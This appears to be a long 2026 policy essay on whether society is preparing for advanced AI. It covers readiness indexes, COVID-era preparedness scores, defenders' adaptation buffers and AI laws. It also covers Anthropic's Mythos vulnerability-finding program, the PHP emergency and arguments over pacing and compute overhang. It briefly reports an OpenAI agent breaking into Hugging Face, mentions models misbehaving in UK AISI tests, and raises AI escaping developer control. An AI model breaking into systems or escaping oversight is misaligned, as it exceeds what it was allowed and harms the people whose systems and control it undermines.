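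One likely explanation is that both indexes reflect how rich and well run a country is. Income per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean together account for 39 percent of the variation in the Oxford scores and 43 percent in the IMF's. Rich and well-run countries may well cope better with AI, so the indexes have some value, but they are poor guides to what a particular country has done to prepare.

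Neither index specifies a level of AI capability or a date. A good score on either doesn't show that a country could contain an engineered pathogen or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. Scores may even rise with a country's exposure to attack. Good digital infrastructure raises a country's readiness score, whereas Gandhi and colleagues treat heavy reliance on the internet as a vulnerability. Both views are reasonable, because the same connections that help a hospital adopt AI also give attackers a way in.

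How prepared a society appears can depend heavily on which threat is considered. Rost (2026) notes in *The Sentience Readiness Index* that the main AI readiness indexes all ignore the possibility that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Rost used language models to help score 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness for that possibility, and the United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100. The scores are very rough, but a country near the top of the usual rankings can be barely prepared for something those rankings leave out.

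### Forecasting readiness for 2030

The forecasting platform Metaculus instead asks people to predict how ready the world will be. Its AGI Readiness Index began at a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference on AI. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that an oracle would answer three questions about the world just before then. Metaculus says they discussed the questions they would ask and narrowed them to eight.

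Each participant then had ten points to divide among the questions. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) reports that two questions tied for the highest weight. One was about laws that would make AI companies follow their own safety policies, admit outside auditors and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. Metaculus also planned a question on whether, before 2 January 2030, a global treaty would establish ways to share the benefits of AI.

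The index is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. Suppose that a certain good answer counts as 100 and a certain bad one as −100, so that a good answer with probability p counts as 100 × (2p − 1). If forecasters put the chance of an auditing law at 60 percent and the chance of a treaty at 10 percent, and the law has three times the weight, the index is

(3 × 20 + 1 × (−80)) ÷ 4 = −5.

A value of −5 could equally come from two events that each have a 47.5 percent chance, so the separate forecasts are more informative than the total. Metaculus updates the value as its users change their forecasts. The picture in Hickman's launch announcement shows invented data, so its figure is not a forecast.

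The index has a clear date, which most national rankings lack. But its main questions are about whether certain rules and records will exist, not whether they will work. A law passed in 2029 could count in full even if the regulator had no staff.

The index can also miss weaknesses because of how its questions were chosen. Hickman explains that participants avoided questions whose answers they thought they knew, because those would waste the oracle's time. That makes sense for forecasting, but a society's worst weaknesses may be the ones everyone expects to persist. If participants were all sure that water companies would still run insecure software in 2030, none would have had a reason to ask about it, and the weakness would not lower the index.

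### Did a preparedness score predict COVID-19 deaths?

No one can yet compare these scores with how countries fare under general AI. The closest test of a preparedness index comes from public health. The Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. It came out in November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the average score was about 40.

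Early results for the Global Health Security Index were poor. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 OECD countries as of 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, testing and the share of patients who had recovered, then combined the four rankings.

| Country | World rank on the 2019 index | Rank for COVID-19 performance, out of 36 | Deaths per million |
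|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 32 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 35 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 36 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 1 | 4 |

Across all 36 countries, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse.

Some of the underlying data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was an impossible 124 percent, while Britain, Spain, Norway and the Netherlands had rates below 1 percent, presumably because they did not track recoveries. The virus had also reached some countries earlier than others. But bad recovery records cannot explain why Britain had over 100 times as many deaths per million as New Zealand. A comparison published by Think Global Health that adjusted for age and the timing of the epidemic still showed a mismatch between preparedness scores and deaths.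 Vietnam ranked 50th on the index but was among the most successful countries at containing the virus at that stage.

The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replies that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. That is a fair defence of the United States' score, which was 83.5 out of 100. It is a weaker defence of the ranking, which placed the United States above New Zealand, because New Zealand coped better.

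A later study was more favourable. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, looked at 183 countries over 2020 and 2021. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal, because countries with weak health systems miss many COVID-19 deaths. They also allowed for age, since the disease is far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have more of them. For each country they calculated

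mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at each age × number of people of that age).

The denominator is the number of people who would have died if each age group had the same COVID-19 death rate as in the United States. Suppose the American rate is 1 per 1,000 for people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 for people 65 or over. Two countries each have a million people and 2,550 excess deaths. In the first, 20 percent of people are 65 or over, so the expected number of deaths is 3,800 and the ratio is 0.67. In the second, only 5 percent are, so the expected number is 1,700 and the ratio is 1.5. The countries have the same excess death rate, but the second did much worse given its younger population.

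Before this adjustment, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have slightly more deaths, but the correlation was only 0.11 and could easily be chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths. Some parts of the index matched the results much better than others.

| Part of the index | Correlation with the age-adjusted ratio |
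|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The last two are too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The whole index accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in deaths between countries, while government effectiveness alone accounts for about 36 percent. General government effectiveness therefore predicted deaths better than pandemic planning did.

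The favourable result is uncertain. Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce it with estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on the deaths that countries reported. Two of the researchers, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 edition of the index. The main analysis used that edition, which came out during the pandemic, so it only partly tested a forecast made beforehand.

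Even after the adjustments, the United States remained an outlier, with a higher mortality ratio than 62 other countries, according to the GHS Index. The Index concluded that results also depend on how a country uses its capacity. A country can have excellent laboratories and still respond badly if its leaders ignore them or its people distrust them. Indicators of capacity will not capture this unless they also cover how decisions are made in a crisis.

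The pandemic results support measuring AI preparedness less by national AI strategies and more by whether a government can carry out difficult tasks of any kind. These results come from one disease, though, and a competent government might still fail against a threat that moves faster or that it doesn't understand. Researchers could also reverse an index's apparent record in the pandemic by changing how they measured the outcome. Anyone who hopes to test AI preparedness scores later should therefore decide now which harms to count and make sure that countries record them in the same way.

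### How long defenders have

Capacity is of little use if it arrives too late. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an adaptation buffer, the interval between a leading model first gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely affordable. At first, few organisations can afford to build a similar model. The cost then falls quickly, and a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and have a limited time to prepare.

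Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes this as an alternative to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever. To show why that would be so hard, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

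Suppose that a leading model learns to break into a common type of industrial control system. The ability becomes widely available after 9 months, and defenders need 14 months to protect most of the systems at risk. If they start at once, society is exposed for 5 months. In general,

months exposed = delay before defenders start + months of protective work − length of the buffer,

or zero if the result is negative. The table shows how the exposure changes.

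| Change to the example | Buffer, in months | Months until most systems are safe | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Defenders start three months late | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| A forecast gives defenders four months' extra warning | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Developers delay wide access by five months | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Better tools shorten the work to ten months | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| The ability appears a year later, but nobody prepares in the meantime | 9 | 14 | 5 |

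Toner recommends both changes that lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep the strongest models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that the buffer starts before the ability exists. Slower progress matters most to the debate about a gradual path, but it gives no protection by itself if defenders wait for the danger to appear and the danger then spreads as quickly as before. Slower progress helps if it lengthens the buffer or if people use the additional time.

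Exposure also varies within those months. If "most" means 90 percent of systems and defenders work at a steady pace, they will have protected about 58 percent when attackers get the ability. Five months of exposure is much worse if the unprotected 42 percent includes hospitals and power stations.

Slower progress can also prevent a backlog when dangerous abilities keep appearing. Suppose a new one appears every 6 months and the same team has to deal with each in turn. The buffer is always 9 months and the work always takes 14. Society is exposed to the first danger for 5 months, the second for 13 and the third for 21, because the team falls further behind each time. If the buffer were the same but new dangers appeared every 14 months, the team would finish each job just as the next danger arose, and each exposure would last 5 months.

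Such a backlog depends more on the transition's peak pace than on its total length. MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought suggest that society might lower that peak by starting sooner. If researchers found more algorithmic improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to discover quickly later. In the example, this would help if it spread the dangers further apart, but the first danger would also arrive earlier, so defenders would have to start earlier too.

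Toner warns that the buffer may be too short even if everyone uses it well. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might also arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

Toner does not apply the idea to AI that escapes human control. That danger can begin inside the developer's laboratory, so delaying the system's spread would give defenders no extra time. They would need any protections in place before the developer switched the system on.

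## Has society used the years since ChatGPT to prepare?

Between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and April 2026, METR's 50 percent time horizon for the best AI models rose from 30 seconds to at least 16 hours. The rise came mostly in small steps, which gave governments, companies and the public several years to prepare. If the case for a gradual path is right, they should have used some of that time, and the dangers that arrived should have done less harm as a result.

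The years since ChatGPT are only a partial test of whether a gradual transition helps society prepare. We can't observe what would have happened if the same models had all arrived in a single week, so any estimate of how much the gradual release helped depends on a guess. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because they all got the models at about the same time, even though their laws differed. People also prepared for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, such as lobbying and rivalry with China. Because the period stops short of general AI, it can show whether people used the time and how they coped with the systems of 2026, but not whether they would cope with stronger ones.

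### How long the laws took

The European Union began work on AI legislation before ChatGPT existed. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. American states began legislating on AI later but moved faster.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force | OpenAI's leading released model, from proposal to force |
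|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024; enforcement against general-purpose models from August 2026 | GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | o1 to the GPT-5 series |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | o1 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Under debate by early 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | GPT-5 series to GPT-6.2 Astra |

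The Commission took more than five years to go from a draft to the power to fine companies such as OpenAI. SB 53 took one year, but California's effort began earlier, with SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed by the governor that September. Even one year is long given how fast AI improves. The time horizon of the best model METR had tested was 40 minutes in December 2024, just before SB 53 was introduced, and 12 hours in February 2026, just after it took effect.

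The state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU has the strongest powers, since the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. None of the four laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

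It is too early to say whether these laws work, because two are not yet in force and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. SB 53 had been in effect for half a year when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, but its requirement to report incidents could hardly have prevented the break-in.

In his June 2026 essay on policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, partly defends the delay. He argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have been poorly targeted, because it was unclear how best to test for the risks and reduce them. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When it fixed a list of requirements in advance, items that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but a legislature cannot change a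 law that quickly.

The American record looks something like the repeated attempts that a gradual path is supposed to allow. Within two and a half years, California's first bill failed, its second required disclosure, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. But Amodei worried in June that these early actions were at least a year behind the technology, which would mean that legislators were learning more slowly than the models improved.

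### Institutions and public opinion

Britain moved faster by setting up an organisation instead of passing a law. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and is now called UK AISI. It has examined several generations of leading models and found misbehaviour in some of them. But it depends on developers for access to their models and cannot stop a release.

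The EU had a law but, in the view of some researchers, no plan. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND study published in December 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues think general AI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. They found that the strategies of the EU and its member states were fragmented and did not match the stakes, and that Europe knew too little about developments at the frontier of AI. They called on the President of the Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from someone with both technical credibility and the highest political standing. The report would cover how Europe could share in the economic gains and stay sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and help keep the world stable.

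They wanted the report within six months, which is fast by EU standards. But they were asking for recommendations three years after ChatGPT, and officials would then have to carry them out.

The public has not grown complacent. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. A single poll's wording can mislead, but *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares five surveys and shows more people negative than positive in all of them. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

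These results count against the objection that small steps make people complacent, at least as far as opinions in the United States go. They don't show that people have prepared or would reward a politician who did, since voters can dislike floods and still give no credit for flood defences. Amodei calls public worry democratic accountability working as it should, and rejects the idea, which he says is popular in the industry, that it is a marketing problem. In his account, the danger is that the worry turns into unfocused anger instead of policy.

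### Mythos and the head start for defenders

Computer security is the best place to look for harm that preparation avoided, because AI became strong there earlier than in most other dangerous fields. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off the market. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Under a scheme it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

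Progress in this one skill had not been gradual. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship had managed two. UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. METR's time horizons for the two Claude models showed little sign of such a jump.

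Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. It expected other developers to match Mythos soon, so the scheme had little time to work from the start. Schneier on Security described the scheme as, in many respects, the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long asked for, though with reservations about what the public was told.

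Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. In October the company replaced it with three tiers of vetted users, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Defenders and open-source maintainers can apply for the first tier. The third, which has the fewest restrictions, is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

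The exact length of the head start is unknown. By August, a researcher had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, to help find one of the most alarming flaws of the year. That suggests the head start lasted three or four months for at least some of what Mythos could do.

### Finding flaws outran fixing them

Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. The industry's public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 48,244 entries in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). That comparison gives only a sense of scale, because companies fix many flaws in their own systems without recording them in the catalogue.

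Outsiders cannot check the partners' numbers, but they can check part of what Anthropic found in open-source software, the freely available code that companies everywhere build on, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of those findings. The table combines Anthropic's figures with counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck, and *Glasswing* by the German writer Cornelißen (2026).

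| | 22 May 2026 | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the models reported finding | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws with a published fix, by Anthropic's count | – | 421 | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |
| Share of checked findings that were real | 90.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the row with 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets those 217 against 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that the ledger did not show as fixed. Cornelißen compared the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and thinks it goes too far. Maintainers had actually published fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report,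 and nothing that Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products appears in the ledger. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be sharp. (Cornelißen runs a small competing scanner.)

Even among the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only about one in eight had been fixed by November (629 of 5,087). Maintainers fixed about 26 a week between early September and early November. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years, and the number of reported flaws roughly doubled over the same two months.

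Some of those reports don't warrant a fix. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Someone still has to read each report to learn whether it warrants a fix. Anthropic admitted in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

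Firms with staff coped much better than open-source projects, which were overwhelmed by the same capability arriving on the same day. Business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to ownership. A company can change its own code at once, whereas an open-source project often relies on volunteers who have to agree on a disclosure date.

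The backlog is itself a risk, because other people are evidently finding the same flaws and some of them may be attackers. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

### Did attacks increase?

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 by mid-November. That is more than twice the total for 2025. AI probably explains much of the rise, but according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, more organisations are now allowed to add entries, so part of the growth is administrative.

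In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rate for all flaws was about the same. A steady share of a doubled total would still mean twice as many exploited flaws, but so far the number exploited within 31 days of publication, when a flaw is most dangerous, has stayed at around 200 per half-year. Garrity, who also did this analysis, concluded that for now frontier AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers.

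That verdict covers the months up to June. Most of the year's surge came later, and many of the newest flaws were published too recently to judge. Attackers are also getting quicker. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes how, in July, attackers were using a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after the fix came out.

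Defenders have sped up as well. Help Net Security reports that the average repair time among one security company's customers fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. That is fast enough against a typical attack but too slow to help against the WordPress one.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found faults in PHP in 2024 that looked worrying but impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that work on the underlying problem stalled and restarted for months.

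In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that attackers could exploit the PHP flaws after all. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that the researcher was working with GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit OpenAI had paid for. The security company Wiz independently confirmed the flaws. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the language, then spent weeks preparing a fix in private so the largest web hosts could install it before anyone published the details.

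The flaws stayed secret almost until the planned announcement. On 17 October, four days before that date, an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to use them, according to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*. Details then leaked about two days early, and the foundation rushed out the fix on 21 October. Britain's cyber agency told anyone who couldn't install it to go offline. The websites of Dutch hospitals and the Port of Rotterdam were offline for a time. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice, as ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* points out.

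Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that a day after the fix, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. By 26 October, the US cyber agency had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some of the experts it spoke to thought the threat was exaggerated.

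Whittaker gives the private fix a good deal of credit for this good result but also says "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to use. The patching figures suggest that luck mattered more. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the announcement, 32.5 million PHP services still ran a vulnerable version, and only about a quarter of those that reveal their version had updated. Installations surged for two days and then fell away. The true number at risk was lower, since some systems receive the fix without changing their version number, and firms such as Cloudflare filtered attacks for customers who had done nothing. Even so, millions of services were exposed and only a handful were broken into, which suggests that attackers found the flaws hard to use. An easier flaw with the same patching record could have done serious harm.

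### Did the head start reduce harm?

Society has probably used the years since ChatGPT to prepare, though nobody can measure how much. Proving it would require a list of attacks that failed because someone had already fixed the flaw they targeted, and no one keeps such a list.

A crude calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. If attackers would have exploited 1.3 percent of the flaws that Glasswing removed, that is about eight of the 629 fixed in open-source software. If owners fixed all of the more than 33,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners have rated high or critical, the same rate gives about 430, close to the nearly 500 that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The real number could lie anywhere between, or outside that range if attackers exploit hidden flaws at a different rate from published ones. The benefit also depends heavily on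 which flaws were removed, because one flaw in a browser can expose more people than a thousand in obscure libraries.

The benefit most likely went to large technology firms, which needed it least. They had the model, the engineers and the right to change their own code, while small projects only got reports. The large firms also make software that billions of people use, so their customers gained too.

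Defenders got a head start only because Anthropic held the model back, which it had no legal duty to do. If it had put Mythos on sale in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. Gradual progress made the head start possible, since Anthropic could see from earlier models what was coming and had partners who already used its products, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would use the opportunity.

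### What insiders think

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, five months after Glasswing began. In the essay, he worries that nobody is ready for what will follow if machine intelligence keeps rising this quickly, and he seems to include OpenAI. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

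On computer security, the essay describes a short period in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Pachocki considers the need for these defences the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. His position is honest but awkward, because if defence depends on the newest models, the people preparing society for AI are often also making it more dangerous.

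Pachocki and Amodei both run or help run companies that would benefit from rules binding their rivals, and stories about AI's terrible power can also be good for business. But they have also seen models that nobody outside has. Pachocki is alarmed about the systems of the next few years, which he expects to bring jumps at least as large as those since 2023, so someone could agree with him completely and still think that society coped tolerably with 2026.

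Amodei gives part of a more hopeful account. He writes that by June the evidence of danger was plain, the public was angry, and policymakers were "unusually open to forward-looking actions". Rival companies had also adopted positions that Anthropic had held for years. The rest of the record offers some support. The first European law took more than five years to become enforceable, while the Illinois law took perhaps a year to pass and take effect. PHP's maintainers were also working on security before the emergency. In June, the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described how an engineer working for the foundation helped other projects handle flaws found by AI. The engineer reproduced each finding and let the maintainers decide whether it was a security problem. Almost all of them were glad of the help.

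I find the hopeful account convincing about what society has learned, but much less so about its capacity to respond. People now notice problems sooner and know whom to call, but they have not hired many more people to fix them. In October 2026, the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, Tom's Hardware reports.

### What if it had all arrived at once?

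If OpenAI had released a model as capable as Mythos in November 2022 instead of ChatGPT, the first sign of its hacking ability might well have been an attack. Neither UK AISI nor any of the four laws existed then. Few programmers had asked a language model to check their code, and nobody had a scheme for giving defenders early access or much idea of what to test for.

There would have been just as many flaws, but people would have had to deal with them all at once. Suppose there are 40,000 flaws and maintainers can fix 10,000 a year. If researchers find them evenly over four years, maintainers can fix each one about as soon as it is found. If researchers find them all on the first day, the average flaw goes unfixed for two years, while attackers also know about it.

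For open-source maintainers, though, 2026 was already rather like the second case. General capability rose in steps, but this particular ability arrived within a couple of months, and the queue has grown ever since. So part of the imagined disaster has really happened, and it strained maintainers but was not a catastrophe, which is mildly reassuring about sudden jumps in one field. But in the imagined 2022, similar jumps would have come at once in biology, fraud, persuasion and office work, and the same few experts and officials would have faced them all.

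The one advantage of a sudden jump is that it could have given defenders a longer head start. In 2026, their head start was short because Anthropic's rivals were only months behind. A company that leapt years ahead of everyone in 2022 could have kept its model private for years while defenders worked through the list. But it would have had to recognise the danger without evidence from earlier models, and then resist selling the most valuable product in the world.

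If the same capabilities had arrived all at once, they would probably have done much more damage, at least in the first year. Most of the difference would have come from practice, because engineers had used weaker models, companies had learned to test before release, and a government institute knew how to check their work. The laws would have made little difference, because when Mythos appeared in April 2026, only one of the three American laws, SB 53, was in force, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking the European rules on such models.

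## Can the transition be slowed on purpose, and at what cost?

Anthropic gave defenders a few months with one model, Mythos, by holding it back. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed a broader measure called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI improves so that safeguards can keep up. Both companies also slowed some of their own work. Whether such delays help depends partly on whether delay can make the eventual jump larger, an older argument that Altman endorsed in 2023.

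### How delay could make the jump larger

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power, algorithms or other inputs that could produce a sudden jump in AI capability once used. If governments banned large training runs for two years but restricted nothing else, an overhang could build up. Genewein and colleagues' yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 3 for algorithms and 2.5 for spending give a rough idea of its possible size.

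| What keeps growing during the ban | Effective compute of the first training run afterwards, compared with the last one before |
|---|---|
| Chips | 2 times |
| Chips and algorithms | 20 times |
| Chips, algorithms and spending | 127 times |

In the last row, developers make in one step the same 127-fold increase that they would have made in several steps over two years without the ban. That scenario is unlikely, because a company that cannot train large models has less reason to buy chips for them. The overhang would also be smaller if the ban restricted chip production or research as well.

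Altman used this argument in OpenAI's 2023 statement to explain why general AI should come early. He considered whether general AI would arrive soon or late and whether the takeoff would be slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". His reasons were that coordination would be easier and the compute overhang would be smaller.

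The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the fullest version of the case. It tries to state the argument as Altman would, though its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept it. The post grants that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still, but argues that it is less likely than an early, slow one. When the post was written, a handful of Western companies led the field, most of them took the risks seriously, and training used so much computing that outsiders could tell who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese and some less cautious. On this view, a leading company might even make the world safer by making full use of the available chips and algorithms right away.

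One reader replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can develop general AI sooner, but they can't make the takeoff that follows gradual.

Another comment compares hurrying with waiting in two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 percent to 50. Hurrying then gives an average chance of 25 percent, against 3 percent for waiting. Almost all of that difference comes from the guess of 50 percent, since both policies would average 3 percent if hurrying raised the chance in the second world only to 6.

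Hurrying to avoid a hardware overhang can also help create one, because a company that pushes ahead shows investors what is possible, and they pay for more chips and more competitors. The post concedes in a footnote that the overhang might not be smaller now if the race intensifies. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and the company has since raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. An overhang is also easier to prevent than the argument assumes if governments can slow hardware as well. Another reader of the post pointed out that chip manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of them could slow it down for everyone.

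### What is a month worth?

Even if hurrying slows the takeoff, it leaves less time beforehand. A comment under the same post gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. If hardware and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops work on algorithms while hardware keeps improving, about three months' worth of progress builds up, which developers use all at once when the pause ends. The pause therefore adds six months before takeoff but shortens the takeoff itself by three.

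A company that hurries gives up six months before takeoff to gain three months during it. Hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it.

The post argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and legislators tend to respond to what already exists. One reader thought months during takeoff were ten times as valuable for alignment research, since several early assumptions in that field had turned out to be wrong. At that rate, three months during takeoff would be worth 30 months beforehand, so the trade would be clearly worthwhile.

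But hurrying would certainly lose the six months and might not gain the three. The table shows how valuable a month during takeoff has to be for the expected gain to equal the loss, depending on the chance that hurrying slows the takeoff.

| Chance that hurrying slows the takeoff by three months | Break-even value of a month during takeoff, in months beforehand |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
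| 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 20 |

The answer also depends on the kind of work. For someone testing how models misbehave, a month with a powerful model may well be worth ten without one. But training inspectors or negotiating a treaty takes years whatever the models can do. For that work, a month is worth about the same before and after powerful models arrive, so giving up several earlier months to gain one later month is a loss.

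The same premise can support slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two with them before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because nobody could have used the time well. Altman, who wanted to reach the valuable months sooner, and Amodei, who wants more of them, could both be right if 2023 was before the takeoff and late 2026 is near its start.

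### Would a later arrival be better?

The overhang argument implies that longer timelines lead to faster takeoffs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that they lead to slower ones. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these and probably the first that AI will automate, so if general AI arrives later, the slower processes are more likely to drive the takeoff. Also, if each improvement is hard to find, AI takes longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it.

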